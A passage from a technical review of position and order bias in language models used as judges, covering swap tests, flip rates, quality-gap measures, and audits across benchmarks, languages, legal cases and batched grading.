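| Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Answer order had almost no effect on GPT-4's judgments when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a base model that was not trained for conversation and often answered poorly. When it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which was close in quality, GPT-4 was barely more consistent than when both answers came from GPT-3.5.

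Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% in maths and coding to 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. The appendix gives these figures without the judge's name. The higher consistency in maths is not evidence of better judging. In a separate test on ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Zheng and colleagues describe the judges as more confident on maths and coding, even though their verdicts were often wrong.

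### Fifteen judges and their preferred slots

Both of these studies used two or three judges and 80 questions. Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and collected over 150,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the judges compared the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a software development benchmark, they compared the work of ten models with a human baseline. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and gave 4,800 verdicts on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench. A smaller experiment used lists of three responses.

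Shi and colleagues repeated a sample of the prompts three times to test whether the inconsistent verdicts were noise. Repetition stability was at least 0.85 for nearly all the judges. The researchers conclude that position bias in capable judges is not due to random variation.

That conclusion fits some judges much better than others. The rate at which two identical calls disagree can be calculated from stability. If one run out of three differs, stability for that prompt is 2/3, a shortfall of 1/3, and two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree. The disagreement rate is twice the shortfall, or slightly less if all three runs differ, which can happen when ties are allowed. The table compares twice the shortfall, as an upper limit on disagreement, with the share of MT-Bench pairs on which the verdict changed when the order was swapped. The last two columns give preference fairness, which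 is negative for primacy and positive for recency.

| Judge | Inconsistent across orders | Disagreement between identical calls, at most | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 6% | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 18% | 8% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 8% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | about 0% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 24% | 20% | −0.04 | −0.07 |
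| Gemini-1.0-pro | 43% | 22% | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 43% | 22% | 0.18 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini were inconsistent on the same share of pairs, but for different reasons. GPT-4o gave nearly the same verdicts every time it saw the same prompt, so order accounts for almost all of its inconsistency. Random variation could account for most of o1-mini's inconsistency. This comparison is approximate because the repeated prompts covered only a sample of the questions and models.

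The preferred slot changed between benchmarks. Gemini-1.0-pro clearly favoured the second slot on MT-Bench and slightly favoured the first on DevBench. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had almost no preference on MT-Bench but favoured the second slot on DevBench. Claude-3-Haiku was consistent on only 23% of DevBench pairs, and it chose the second slot in nearly all of the rest. Shi and colleagues infer that position bias depends on the task as well as the judge. But the two benchmarks also have different prompts, and only one allowed ties (DevBench according to the main text, MT-Bench according to the appendix), so the subject matter may not be what changed the preferred slot.

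### Measuring the quality gap

Shi and colleagues used regression to see which factors predicted consistency, adding and removing factors one at a time and keeping those that improved the fit enough to justify a more complicated model. On MT-Bench, dropping the quality gap increased the unexplained variation by 25%, about as much as dropping the judge's identity, while dropping average answer length increased it by 0.1%. On DevBench, the figures were 24% for the quality gap and 0.5% for length, and the judge's identity mattered far more than either.

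The result for length concerns only the answers' average length, so it suggests that judges cope about as well with long texts as with short ones. A large difference in length between two answers could still make a judge's verdict more stable, by leading the judge to prefer the same answer in both orders.

There is a more serious problem with the quality gap, because Shi and colleagues calculated it from the judges' own verdicts. Let *w* be the share of questions on which the judge prefers a model's answer in both orders, and *l* the share on which it prefers the baseline's answer in both. All other questions, whether tied or inconsistent, count as half a win. The model's win rate is then

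*w* + ½(1 − *w* − *l*),

and the quality gap is the distance between this win rate and 50%, which simplifies to

quality gap = ½|*w* − *l*|.

The gap is at most half the share of consistent verdicts, because *w* + *l* cannot exceed that share. Inconsistent verdicts therefore reduce the measured gap, whatever the answers are like.

Suppose a model's answers are better than the baseline's on all 100 questions. One judge prefers them in both orders on 90 questions and flips on 10, which gives a quality gap of 0.45. Another prefers them in both orders on 40 and flips on 60, which gives a gap of 0.20. Both judges saw the same answers, but the smaller gap makes the less consistent judge's task look harder. On a plot of consistency against win rate, arithmetic guarantees part of the curve, because the win rate can't be close to 0% or 100% unless consistency is high.

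The measure is also an average over many questions, so a model that wins half its comparisons and loses the other half, all by wide margins, has a quality gap of zero even though none of its pairs was close. Shi and colleagues chose their factors after collecting the verdicts and call the study exploratory. Their regression is compatible with the quality-gap account but cannot establish it.

A better test sets the gap in quality between answers before any judge sees them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. In the easy set, each question had answers from six models of very unequal ability, from Gemini-2.5-Pro down to Llama-3.2-1B. In the hard set, all six answers came from Gemini-2.5-Flash. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers to each question in both orders, with ties allowed.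 The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, including changes to or from a tie.

| Judge | Answers from six unequal models | Six answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
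| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

All thirteen judges were less consistent on the hard set, and for most of them the inconsistency rate roughly tripled. Two checks support the assumption that the hard set's answers were closer in quality. A separate reward model gave them more similar scores, and human annotators needed an average of 10.4 minutes per comparison, compared with 7.3 for the easy set. Gemini-2.5-Flash's writing style does not seem to explain the difference. When Feng and colleagues replaced its answers with ones from Qwen3-235B, the inconsistency rate for the judge they retested changed only from 38.8% to 38.6%.

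Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The human figures therefore include ordinary disagreement between people and are not directly comparable with the others.

This experiment avoids the circularity and shows that judges become less consistent when answers are closer in quality. It does not show how much of the added inconsistency comes from order, because the judges ran at their default temperature and random changes of verdict also become more common on close pairs. Feng and colleagues ran two of the judges ten times and found that the overall rates barely changed. That doesn't rule out noise, because even random verdicts would produce a steady overall rate across 9,750 pairs.

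### Moving the article

Answers from the same model can still differ in length, and judges tend to prefer longer texts. In November 2026 Zarei and colleagues published a swap test that removed most of the difference in length. Four open models summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and software sent each summary back for revision until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner before this step, and about 57% after it.

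Four judges then compared every pair of models on every article, which made 1,200 pairs per judge. They saw each pair in both orders and had to choose a winner. Zarei and colleagues ran the whole test twice, once with the article before the two summaries and once with the article after them. Flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%.

| Judge | Article before: first slot both times | Article before: second slot both times | Article after: first slot both times | Article after: second slot both times |
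|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |

An article placed before the two summaries is next to the first, and one placed after them is next to the second. The judges favoured the slot beside the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Moving the article from before the summaries to after them reversed the preference for three of the four judges. Among the pairs that flipped, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from a near-total preference for the first slot to a strong preference for the second, but GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both layouts.

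One of the seven cases is too close to be strong evidence. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b favoured the second slot over the first by one percentage point, or 12 pairs out of 1,200, and this judge often changed its verdict even on identical prompts. The flip rates were fairly stable. In three repeats on 50 of the articles, all with the article last, no judge's rate varied by more than 5.3 points.

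The reversal also helps to rule out a preference for labels. The first summary was "Summary A" in both layouts, so a bias toward the letter A would have favored it both times. Being next to the article is a plausible explanation, but the layouts differ in other ways. For example, moving the article to the end also separates the second summary from the final question. A useful further test would be to put the article between the summaries, so that both are next to it.

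These results make it harder to describe a judge as having a primacy or recency bias. For three of these judges, the direction of the bias depended on the position of an unrelated part of the prompt. Studies that each use a single layout could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### How far the quality gap explains flips

Zarei and colleagues found almost no difference in similarity between the pairs of summaries that flipped and those that did not. If judges flip when they can hardly tell two texts apart, the flipped pairs might be expected to be more alike. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity was 0.876 for flipped pairs and 0.868 for stable ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. A second measure, which compares who does what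 to whom in each summary, gave 0.375 and 0.371.

Zarei and colleagues think the judges fell back on position because the prompt forced them to choose between answers so evenly matched that they had little other basis for choosing. In their view, this was true of nearly all the pairs, so the flips did not come from a particular group of difficult pairs.

However, two summaries can match almost word for word while one gets a key number wrong, and two very different summaries can be equally good, so similarity doesn't reliably indicate a small difference in quality. All the pairs were also highly similar, which left little variation to compare. The finding therefore doesn't refute the quality-gap account, but it doesn't confirm it either, because Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries to measure the gap directly.

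Another of their results is some evidence against the simple version of the account, in which flips under forced choice come mainly from pairs the judge sees as equal. When they allowed ties, the pairs that judges called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs on which the judge picked a winner each time. The similarity measure can therefore pick up some of what leads judges to see two summaries as equal. If the simple version were right, flipped and stable pairs should have differed more in similarity than they did.

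The quality gap cannot be the whole explanation. Moving the article from the start to the end cut DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate from 53% to 33% and raised GPT-5-mini's from 27% to 49%, even though the summaries, and therefore the quality gaps between them, stayed the same. In terms of the slot-bonus model, the layout changed the bonus.

### Which verdict is right

Verdicts that stay the same when the two answers are swapped tend to agree with one another. Zarei and colleagues examined groups of three summaries of the same article, keeping only those where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these groups contained a contradiction, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. But few groups qualified. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, only 117 of 800 did.

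More consistent judges also tend to be more accurate. Feng and colleagues ranked their thirteen judges by how often their verdicts changed and by their error rates on two benchmarks with known answers. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.80 for the deliberately misleading pairs in LLMBar and 0.89 for RewardBench 2. The judges ranged from small open models to some of the best available in 2025, so differences in general ability could explain much of the correlation.

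A swap test is much less informative about a single verdict, because when the two orders give different verdicts, only an answer key can show which is right. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, used JudgeBench's answer key to check four small open judges on 534 pairs. The judges flipped on 32% to 50% of the pairs. Repeating the same order for 100 pairs changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, so randomness does not explain the flips.

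On pairs where swapping the answers changed the verdict, the verdict from the first order was correct 47% to 51% of the time, depending on the judge. The verdict from the second order was therefore correct 49% to 53% of the time, so both orders were about as accurate as random guessing.

Shaik and colleagues found that the judges were correct on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict did not flip. Stability was therefore a useful sign, but the remaining 31% to 40% of stable verdicts were wrong in both orders, and a swap test alone could not have detected these errors.

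## Audits of many judges across tasks and languages

Several groups ran swap tests on many judges in 2026. Swapping the order changed from 2% to roughly 90% of a judge's verdicts, depending on the judge and what it was judging. The strongest models' verdicts usually changed least, but the same model could look stable in one audit and unreliable in another.

### Twenty-one judges on two benchmarks

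Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, using a single English prompt template and a temperature of zero. They measured net bias for all 21, but only on MT-Bench. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and 17 judges scored below 0.06. They also measured flip rates on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench for 17 of the 21 judges, ten of which are shown in the table.

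| Judge | Net bias, MT-Bench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Match with JudgeBench labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
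| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.935 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.889 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 69.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |

The median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, which Norman and colleagues attribute to JudgeBench being harder. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell. The quality gap between answers could explain both patterns. A judge that misses the subtle error in a JudgeBench pair has two almost equal answers to choose between, but detecting the error makes the better one clear. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct response about 96% of the time, so JudgeBench may have given them fewer close calls than MT-Bench, where the better answer is often a matter of taste.

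A judge can give highly repeatable verdicts and still be sensitive to order. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges on MT-Bench and also the highest flip rate, so random variation explains almost none of its flips. For some other judges, random variation could explain most of the flips, even at temperature zero. GPT-5.4-mini's repeated runs imply that two identical calls disagreed on up to 11% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with a flip rate of 13.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding figures are 4.2% and 3.8%, so its MT-Bench results show no clear sign of order sensitivity.

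The ranking by net bias is less reliable than the ranking by flip rate. For nine of the 17 judges, including Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, net bias is more than half the flip rate, which is impossible under forced choice. Some of the apparent preference for a slot may therefore result from how often a judge called a tie.

A low net bias is also weak evidence that a judge is good. GPT-5.4-mini had one of the lowest, at 0.013, but it agreed with the human labels on MT-Bench less than any other judge did (kappa 0.376, compared with a high of 0.511). Kappas varied far more on JudgeBench, from 0.271 to 0.875, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth there.

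The audit does not show how these models behave when they reason before answering. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off or cut it to a minimum for most of the models that offer it, so that the judges would be comparable and would not run out of space before giving a verdict. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a net bias of 0.002, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.125, as an example of variation within a model family. But part of that difference may come from reasoning, since Pro had a budget of 128 tokens for it and Flash had none.

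### Seven languages and five criteria

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns English. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Twelve judges saw every pair in both orders. In each reply, a judge compared the two answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could declare ties.

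On average, the judges kept 64.8% of their verdicts when the order changed. They chose the first slot both times in 15.0% of cases and the second slot both times in 4.2%. In the remaining 16%, the verdict changed to or from a tie.

Weak judges lower this average. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.8% and GPT-5 83.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B kept only 31.1%. Three small models often failed to return a readable verdict, and without them the average rises to 73.4%.

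Mikhailov and colleagues summarise slot preference with a position score, which counts +1 for choosing the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie, then averages over both orders. Without ties, the score's absolute value would be twice the net bias. Qwen3-32B changed 31.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, even though its score of −0.01 shows almost no net preference for either slot.

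| Language | Position score | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.21 | 18.9% | 2.2% | 60.3% |
| Norwegian | +0.20 | 16.9% | 2.9% | 59.1% |
| Spanish | +0.20 | 17.4% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Urdu | +0.11 | 11.5% | 2.2% | 73.4% |
| French | +0.09 | 14.4% | 6.1% | 64.6% |
| Yoruba | +0.08 | 13.0% | 7.4% | 65.6% |
| Hindi | +0.07 | 12.3% | 5.8% | 71.1% |

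Judges tended to favour the answer shown first in every language. They were more consistent in Urdu, Hindi and Yoruba than in English, even though those languages have little training data.

This probably does not mean that the judges understand Urdu better. The English set contains 105 extra instructions and answers from older models. The judges also received one prompt template for French and Hindi and another for the other five languages. In Yoruba, Phi-4-mini returned a readable verdict 1.9% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.9%, so two of the judges that most favored the first slot contributed few usable comparisons. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to language alone.

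The quality gap between answers may also explain some of the pattern. Human annotators rated only 2.0% of the Hindi pairs as ties on overall quality, which suggests that one answer was usually better. The judges also agreed with the annotators most in Hindi and Urdu.

Comparisons between criteria are cleaner because they use the same pairs of answers. The position score was highest for relevance (+0.20) and lowest for naturalness (+0.06). The naturalness score is low partly because opposite preferences cancel out, as the judges chose the first slot in both orders in 13.2% of cases and the second slot in both orders in 8.6%. They kept 65.5% of their naturalness verdicts when the order was swapped, only slightly more than the 61.9% for relevance. Verdicts on overall quality were the most stable, at 70.3%.

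Zarei and colleagues found that order sensitivity varied much more between criteria when their judges analysed each science summary before comparing them and could declare a tie. The median share of verdicts that changed when the summaries swapped places was 42.7% for informativeness and 4.0% for fluency. Judging informativeness requires deciding which facts matter most. The judges often called fluent summaries equal in both orders, so a judge can look stable on a criterion because it rarely expresses a preference.

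### Rulings in legal disputes

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether the order of the parties' arguments affects how language models decide court cases. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one human judge had dissented. Other language models wrote arguments for each side. The judge model then read the facts, the legal issue and one argument per party, and had to name a winner.

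For the order test, Suttle and Lillis reused trials in which GPT-4o had argued one side and GPT-5.1 the other, and reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. They chose this pairing because it had the largest difference in persuasiveness, which should make a ruling harder to overturn by changing the order. They tested 20 configurations, mostly the same models with different amounts of reasoning.

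Reversing the order changed between 11.2% and 57.8% of the rulings. As a rough control for randomness, Suttle and Lillis also had each judge decide the cases repeatedly without arguments, and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. If that share is *s*, two identical calls disagree at most 2*s*(1 − *s*) of the time on average. The last column below uses this formula.

| Judge | Ruling changed with the order | Rulings for the party listed first | Disagreement between identical calls, at most |
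|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 11.2% | 51.3% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | 23.3% | 40.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24.1% | 56.9% | 21.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 40.3% |

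Suttle and Lillis conclude that order mattered well beyond the models' ordinary instability. That holds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but chance could explain all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes. The control is also imperfect, because a judge may be more or less certain once it has read the arguments. Repeating the full prompt in the same order would settle how much of the change is due to chance.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had almost no net preference for either position, but it changed more than half of its rulings when the order was swapped, compared with about 50% for a judge that picks at random.

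The paper's text lists eight configurations with a significant preference for one position, but the detailed results support only seven. The eighth, a Gemini model, has a p-value of 0.743. Of the seven, DeepSeek-reasoner and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on favoured the party listed first. Mistral Small, Magistral Small, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, and both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second.

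Seven may still be too few, because the significance test treats the two rulings on each trial as independent and includes the stable trials, which cannot reveal a preference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget, the published percentages imply that 21 of 116 trials changed, 18 in favour of the second party and three in favour of the first. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the paper's test does not count it as significant. All the trials come from the same 15 cases, however, so even this calculation overstates the amount of independent evidence.

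### Newer judges and the effect of reasoning

Evidence on judges released since mid-2026 comes from small checks inside papers about other subjects. The most recent is in *CodeHOI* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write code to animate a hand handling an object. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra and Sol, all at high reasoning effort, compared 120 pairs of animations in both orders. Their preferences changed between orders on 11.7% to 20.0% of the pairs, with Claude Opus 5.5 having the highest rate. With only 120 pairs, the margin of error for a single judge is about seven percentage points, and the figures do not separate the effect of order from random variation. Still, they suggest that order can matter for recent models even with reasoning switched on.

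GPT-5.6-terra-pro did worse in *mimeo* (2026), a study of whether agents can learn an expert's approach from the expert's public work. In one experiment, the model gave the same verdict in both orders on 72% of pairs when asked about quality and 54% when asked about alignment. In a second experiment, the figures were 75% for quality and 79% for alignment. The judges could declare ties, so some of the changed verdicts were probably switches between a tie and a preference rather than full reversals.

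There appear to be no published swap tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models or Google's Gemini 4.

In the legal results, judges that reasoned for longer were not consistently less sensitive to order. Suttle and Lillis tested ten pairs of configurations that differed mainly in reasoning. The version with more reasoning changed its ruling more often in seven pairs, less often in two and equally often in one. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The exception was GPT-5-nano, whose rate fell from 57.8% to 31.0% with more reasoning.

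*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It separates a model's preference for the word "yes" or "no" from the effect of position. On its scale, where zero means no effect, Claude Opus 5 went from −0.094 with reasoning off to +0.017 at the maximum setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from −0.127 to −0.061, although the confidence intervals overlap. The study tested yes-or-no moral verdicts rather than comparisons of two responses, so the benefit may not carry over to pairwise judging.

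### Why audits of the same judge disagree

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks fairly stable in the audit by Norman and colleagues, with a net bias of 0.041 and a flip rate of 12.3% on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found it much less stable when comparing news summaries from the SummEval dataset. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second slot both times on 794 of them and the first slot both times on one. If these counts cover the 1,000 comparisons that the paper analyses elsewhere, the net bias was about 0.4, roughly ten times the MT-Bench figure.

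Zhang and colleagues fit a separate slot parameter for each judge, using a model that allows for ties. Twice their parameter equals the slot bonus *b* in the Bradley-Terry model described earlier. Their estimates were:

| Judge | Slot bonus *b* | Odds of choosing the second of two equally good summaries, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 3 to 1 |
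| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 110 to 1 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's estimate is compatible with no slot preference. Claude Haiku 4.5's split was 794 to 1, and the judges ran at temperature zero, so random variation cannot explain the result. The cause could be the task, the prompt or how close the summaries were in quality, and the experiment does not distinguish between these. Someone who had chosen Haiku for its MT-Bench results would have had no reason to expect this.

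GPT-4o-mini appears in more audits than most judges, so it is useful for finding where the differences come from. The table combines the new audits with the experiment by Feng and colleagues described in the previous section. It counts every changed verdict, including changes to or from a tie if the judge could declare one.

| Audit | What GPT-4o-mini compared | Verdict changed | Favoured slot, where known |
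|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench answers | 12.7% | – |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench answers | 38.0% | – |
| Feng and colleagues | Answers from six unequal models | 16.4% | – |
| Feng and colleagues | Six answers from one model | 50.2% | – |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Answers in seven languages | 33.0% | First |
| Zhang and colleagues | News summaries | 329 pairs, probably of 1,000 | Second |
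| Zarei and colleagues | Science summaries, article first | 28.0% | Second |
| Zarei and colleagues | Science summaries, article last | 45.9% | Second |

Much of the variation comes from the pairs being compared. Norman and colleagues used the same judge and prompt template on both benchmarks, but the rate was three times as high on one as on the other. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports this. It tested six other judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on school reading passages and student essays, and found position bias mostly when the two texts were close together on the scale being judged.

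The prompt also has an effect. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose by 18 points when Zarei and colleagues moved the article within the prompt. The model favoured the second slot in both of their layouts but the first slot in the multilingual audit, where it was judging pairs of answers to instructions rather than pairs of article summaries. That audit also used a different prompt, so it is unclear whether the task or the wording reversed the preference.

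Allowing ties can raise or lower the rate of changed verdicts. When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 28.0% to 37.7% with the article first, but fell from 45.9% to 42.8% with the article last. Across four judges and two layouts, total changes increased in six of the eight cases, while strict reversals decreased in seven.

The apparent size of position bias also depends on the metric. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini had a net bias of only 0.047 but a flip rate of 0.127. Soumik's 2026 comparison of debiasing methods likewise found position bias of at most 0.04, which can be consistent with flip rates several times higher elsewhere. But one of the 18 judges in *OSCAR* (2026) chose the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts on pairs shown in both orders, a preference that would be obvious on either metric.

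Two judges with the same flip rate may not be equally useful. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, consistency on pairs far apart in quality correlated strongly with better rankings of the texts (0.90), but consistency on close pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). A judge may still rank a whole class of essays well if its verdict flips only on nearly equal pairs, but probably not if it also flips when one essay is much stronger.

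## Order effects in batches, lists and rubrics

A pair of responses has only two orders, so a swap test covers both. With more items, showing a list forwards and backwards leaves most orders untested. In a batch of 25 comments, reversal puts each comment in at most two of the 25 slots. The thirteenth comment never moves, and every comment keeps the same neighbours. A judge could pass that test and still change many verdicts when someone shuffles the batch.

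### Regrouping the same items

In October 2026 Xie and Alanwar published the most detailed test of batch grading so far. It covers three tasks with 2,000 items each. The judges rated social-media comments for harm on a five-level scale, marked students' short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and guessed the star ratings of business reviews from their text. Xie and Alanwar reduced each rating to a yes-or-no decision: whether a comment was at least insulting or harassing, whether an answer was fully correct, and whether a review gave four stars or more. Every judge graded each item alone, then in batches of 25, with each task's 2,000 items randomly grouped three times. The judges always wrote their most likely next token, so sampling added no randomness to their verdicts.

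One science question asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. A student answered, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which the human grader marked correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when given the answer alone, assigning "correct" a probability of 97%. In two of the three random batches, it marked the same answer partially correct. Renaming the labels on the items or rewording the instruction did not change its verdict, whether it graded the answer alone or in the first of those batches.

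Any edit to a prompt changes a few decisions, so Xie and Alanwar compared regrouping with edits that should not matter. The table shows the share of decisions that changed. "Minor edit" is the largest share changed by renaming the labels, rewording the instruction or running the same prompts one at a time.

| Judge | Harm: new batches | Harm: minor edit | Short answers: new batches | Short answers: minor edit |
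|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% | 3.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% | 5.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 4.3% |

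The models with 14 to 32 billion parameters were somewhat more stable than the smaller ones, but Qwen3-32B changed about as many harm decisions as Qwen3-8B. Decisions based on star ratings were much more stable. New batches changed the predicted rating for 16% to 21% of reviews but changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the decisions, because most changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar set a minimum effect that both tasks added to the original harm task had to meet. Only the short-answer task met it, so they limit their claim of a general effect to tasks with real ambiguity.

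These effects barely showed up in aggregate accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010 for the five smaller models. On harm, batching raised it by 0.011 to 0.057 for the four larger models. When those models scored comments one at a time, they put many of them on the same harm level, and the ties lowered their AUROC.

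Accuracy can stay the same while decisions change because two runs can make equally many errors on different items. If the error rates of two runs are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and both runs are wrong on a share *e*₁₂ of the items, then

share of decisions that differ = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*e*₁₂.

Two runs that are each wrong on 25% of items could agree on everything or differ on half of all decisions. The judges' error rates on harm and short answers were between 20% and 38%, so many decisions could have changed between runs without changing the error rate.

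Batching also changed how strict some judges were. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when judging them one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%. The direction varied between models. In an earlier run on a partly different sample, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 58% of comments about race when judging them one at a time and 35% in batches, while GLM-4-9B's share rose from 49% to 55%.

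There is less evidence on proprietary models. Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect in a moderation system for Chinese video comments that sends 16 comments per request to a closed model. On two public test sets, batching changed 9.2% and 10.7% of that model's decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%. They did not test any of the leading commercial models.

### Neighbours, slots and company

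A new random grouping changes which other items share an item's prompt (the membership), the order of those neighbours, and the slot the item occupies. Only the last two count as order sensitivity. Xie and Alanwar rebuilt the batches in four ways to separate the three effects. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B on harm, averaged over the three groupings, so the last figure differs slightly from the table above.

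| What changes for an item | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 9.3% |
| Order of the neighbours and slot | 12.8% |
| Order of the neighbours and membership | 13.0% |
| Order of the neighbours, slot and membership | 14.9% |

Shuffling the same 25 comments changed nearly as many decisions as putting each comment among 24 different ones. Across the five smaller models and both ambiguous tasks, shuffling alone changed 10.2% to 20.6% of decisions.

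The shares can be worked out by subtraction. Half of each flip rate is the average variance in an item's decision that comes from whatever was changed, and variances from independent sources add up. Shuffling the same comments leaves out only the variance that membership causes by itself. Membership's share of the flips is therefore

(14.9 − 12.8) / 14.9 ≈ 14%.

By the same calculation with the slot held fixed, the slot accounts for about an eighth, the order of the neighbours for about 70%, and the combination of slot and membership for the small remainder. The 9.3% in the first row understates the effect of the neighbours' order, because a fifth of the items used to calculate it were in the first slot, where the judge writes its verdict before any others. Only 4.0% of decisions in that slot changed when the neighbours were reordered, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the other slots tested.

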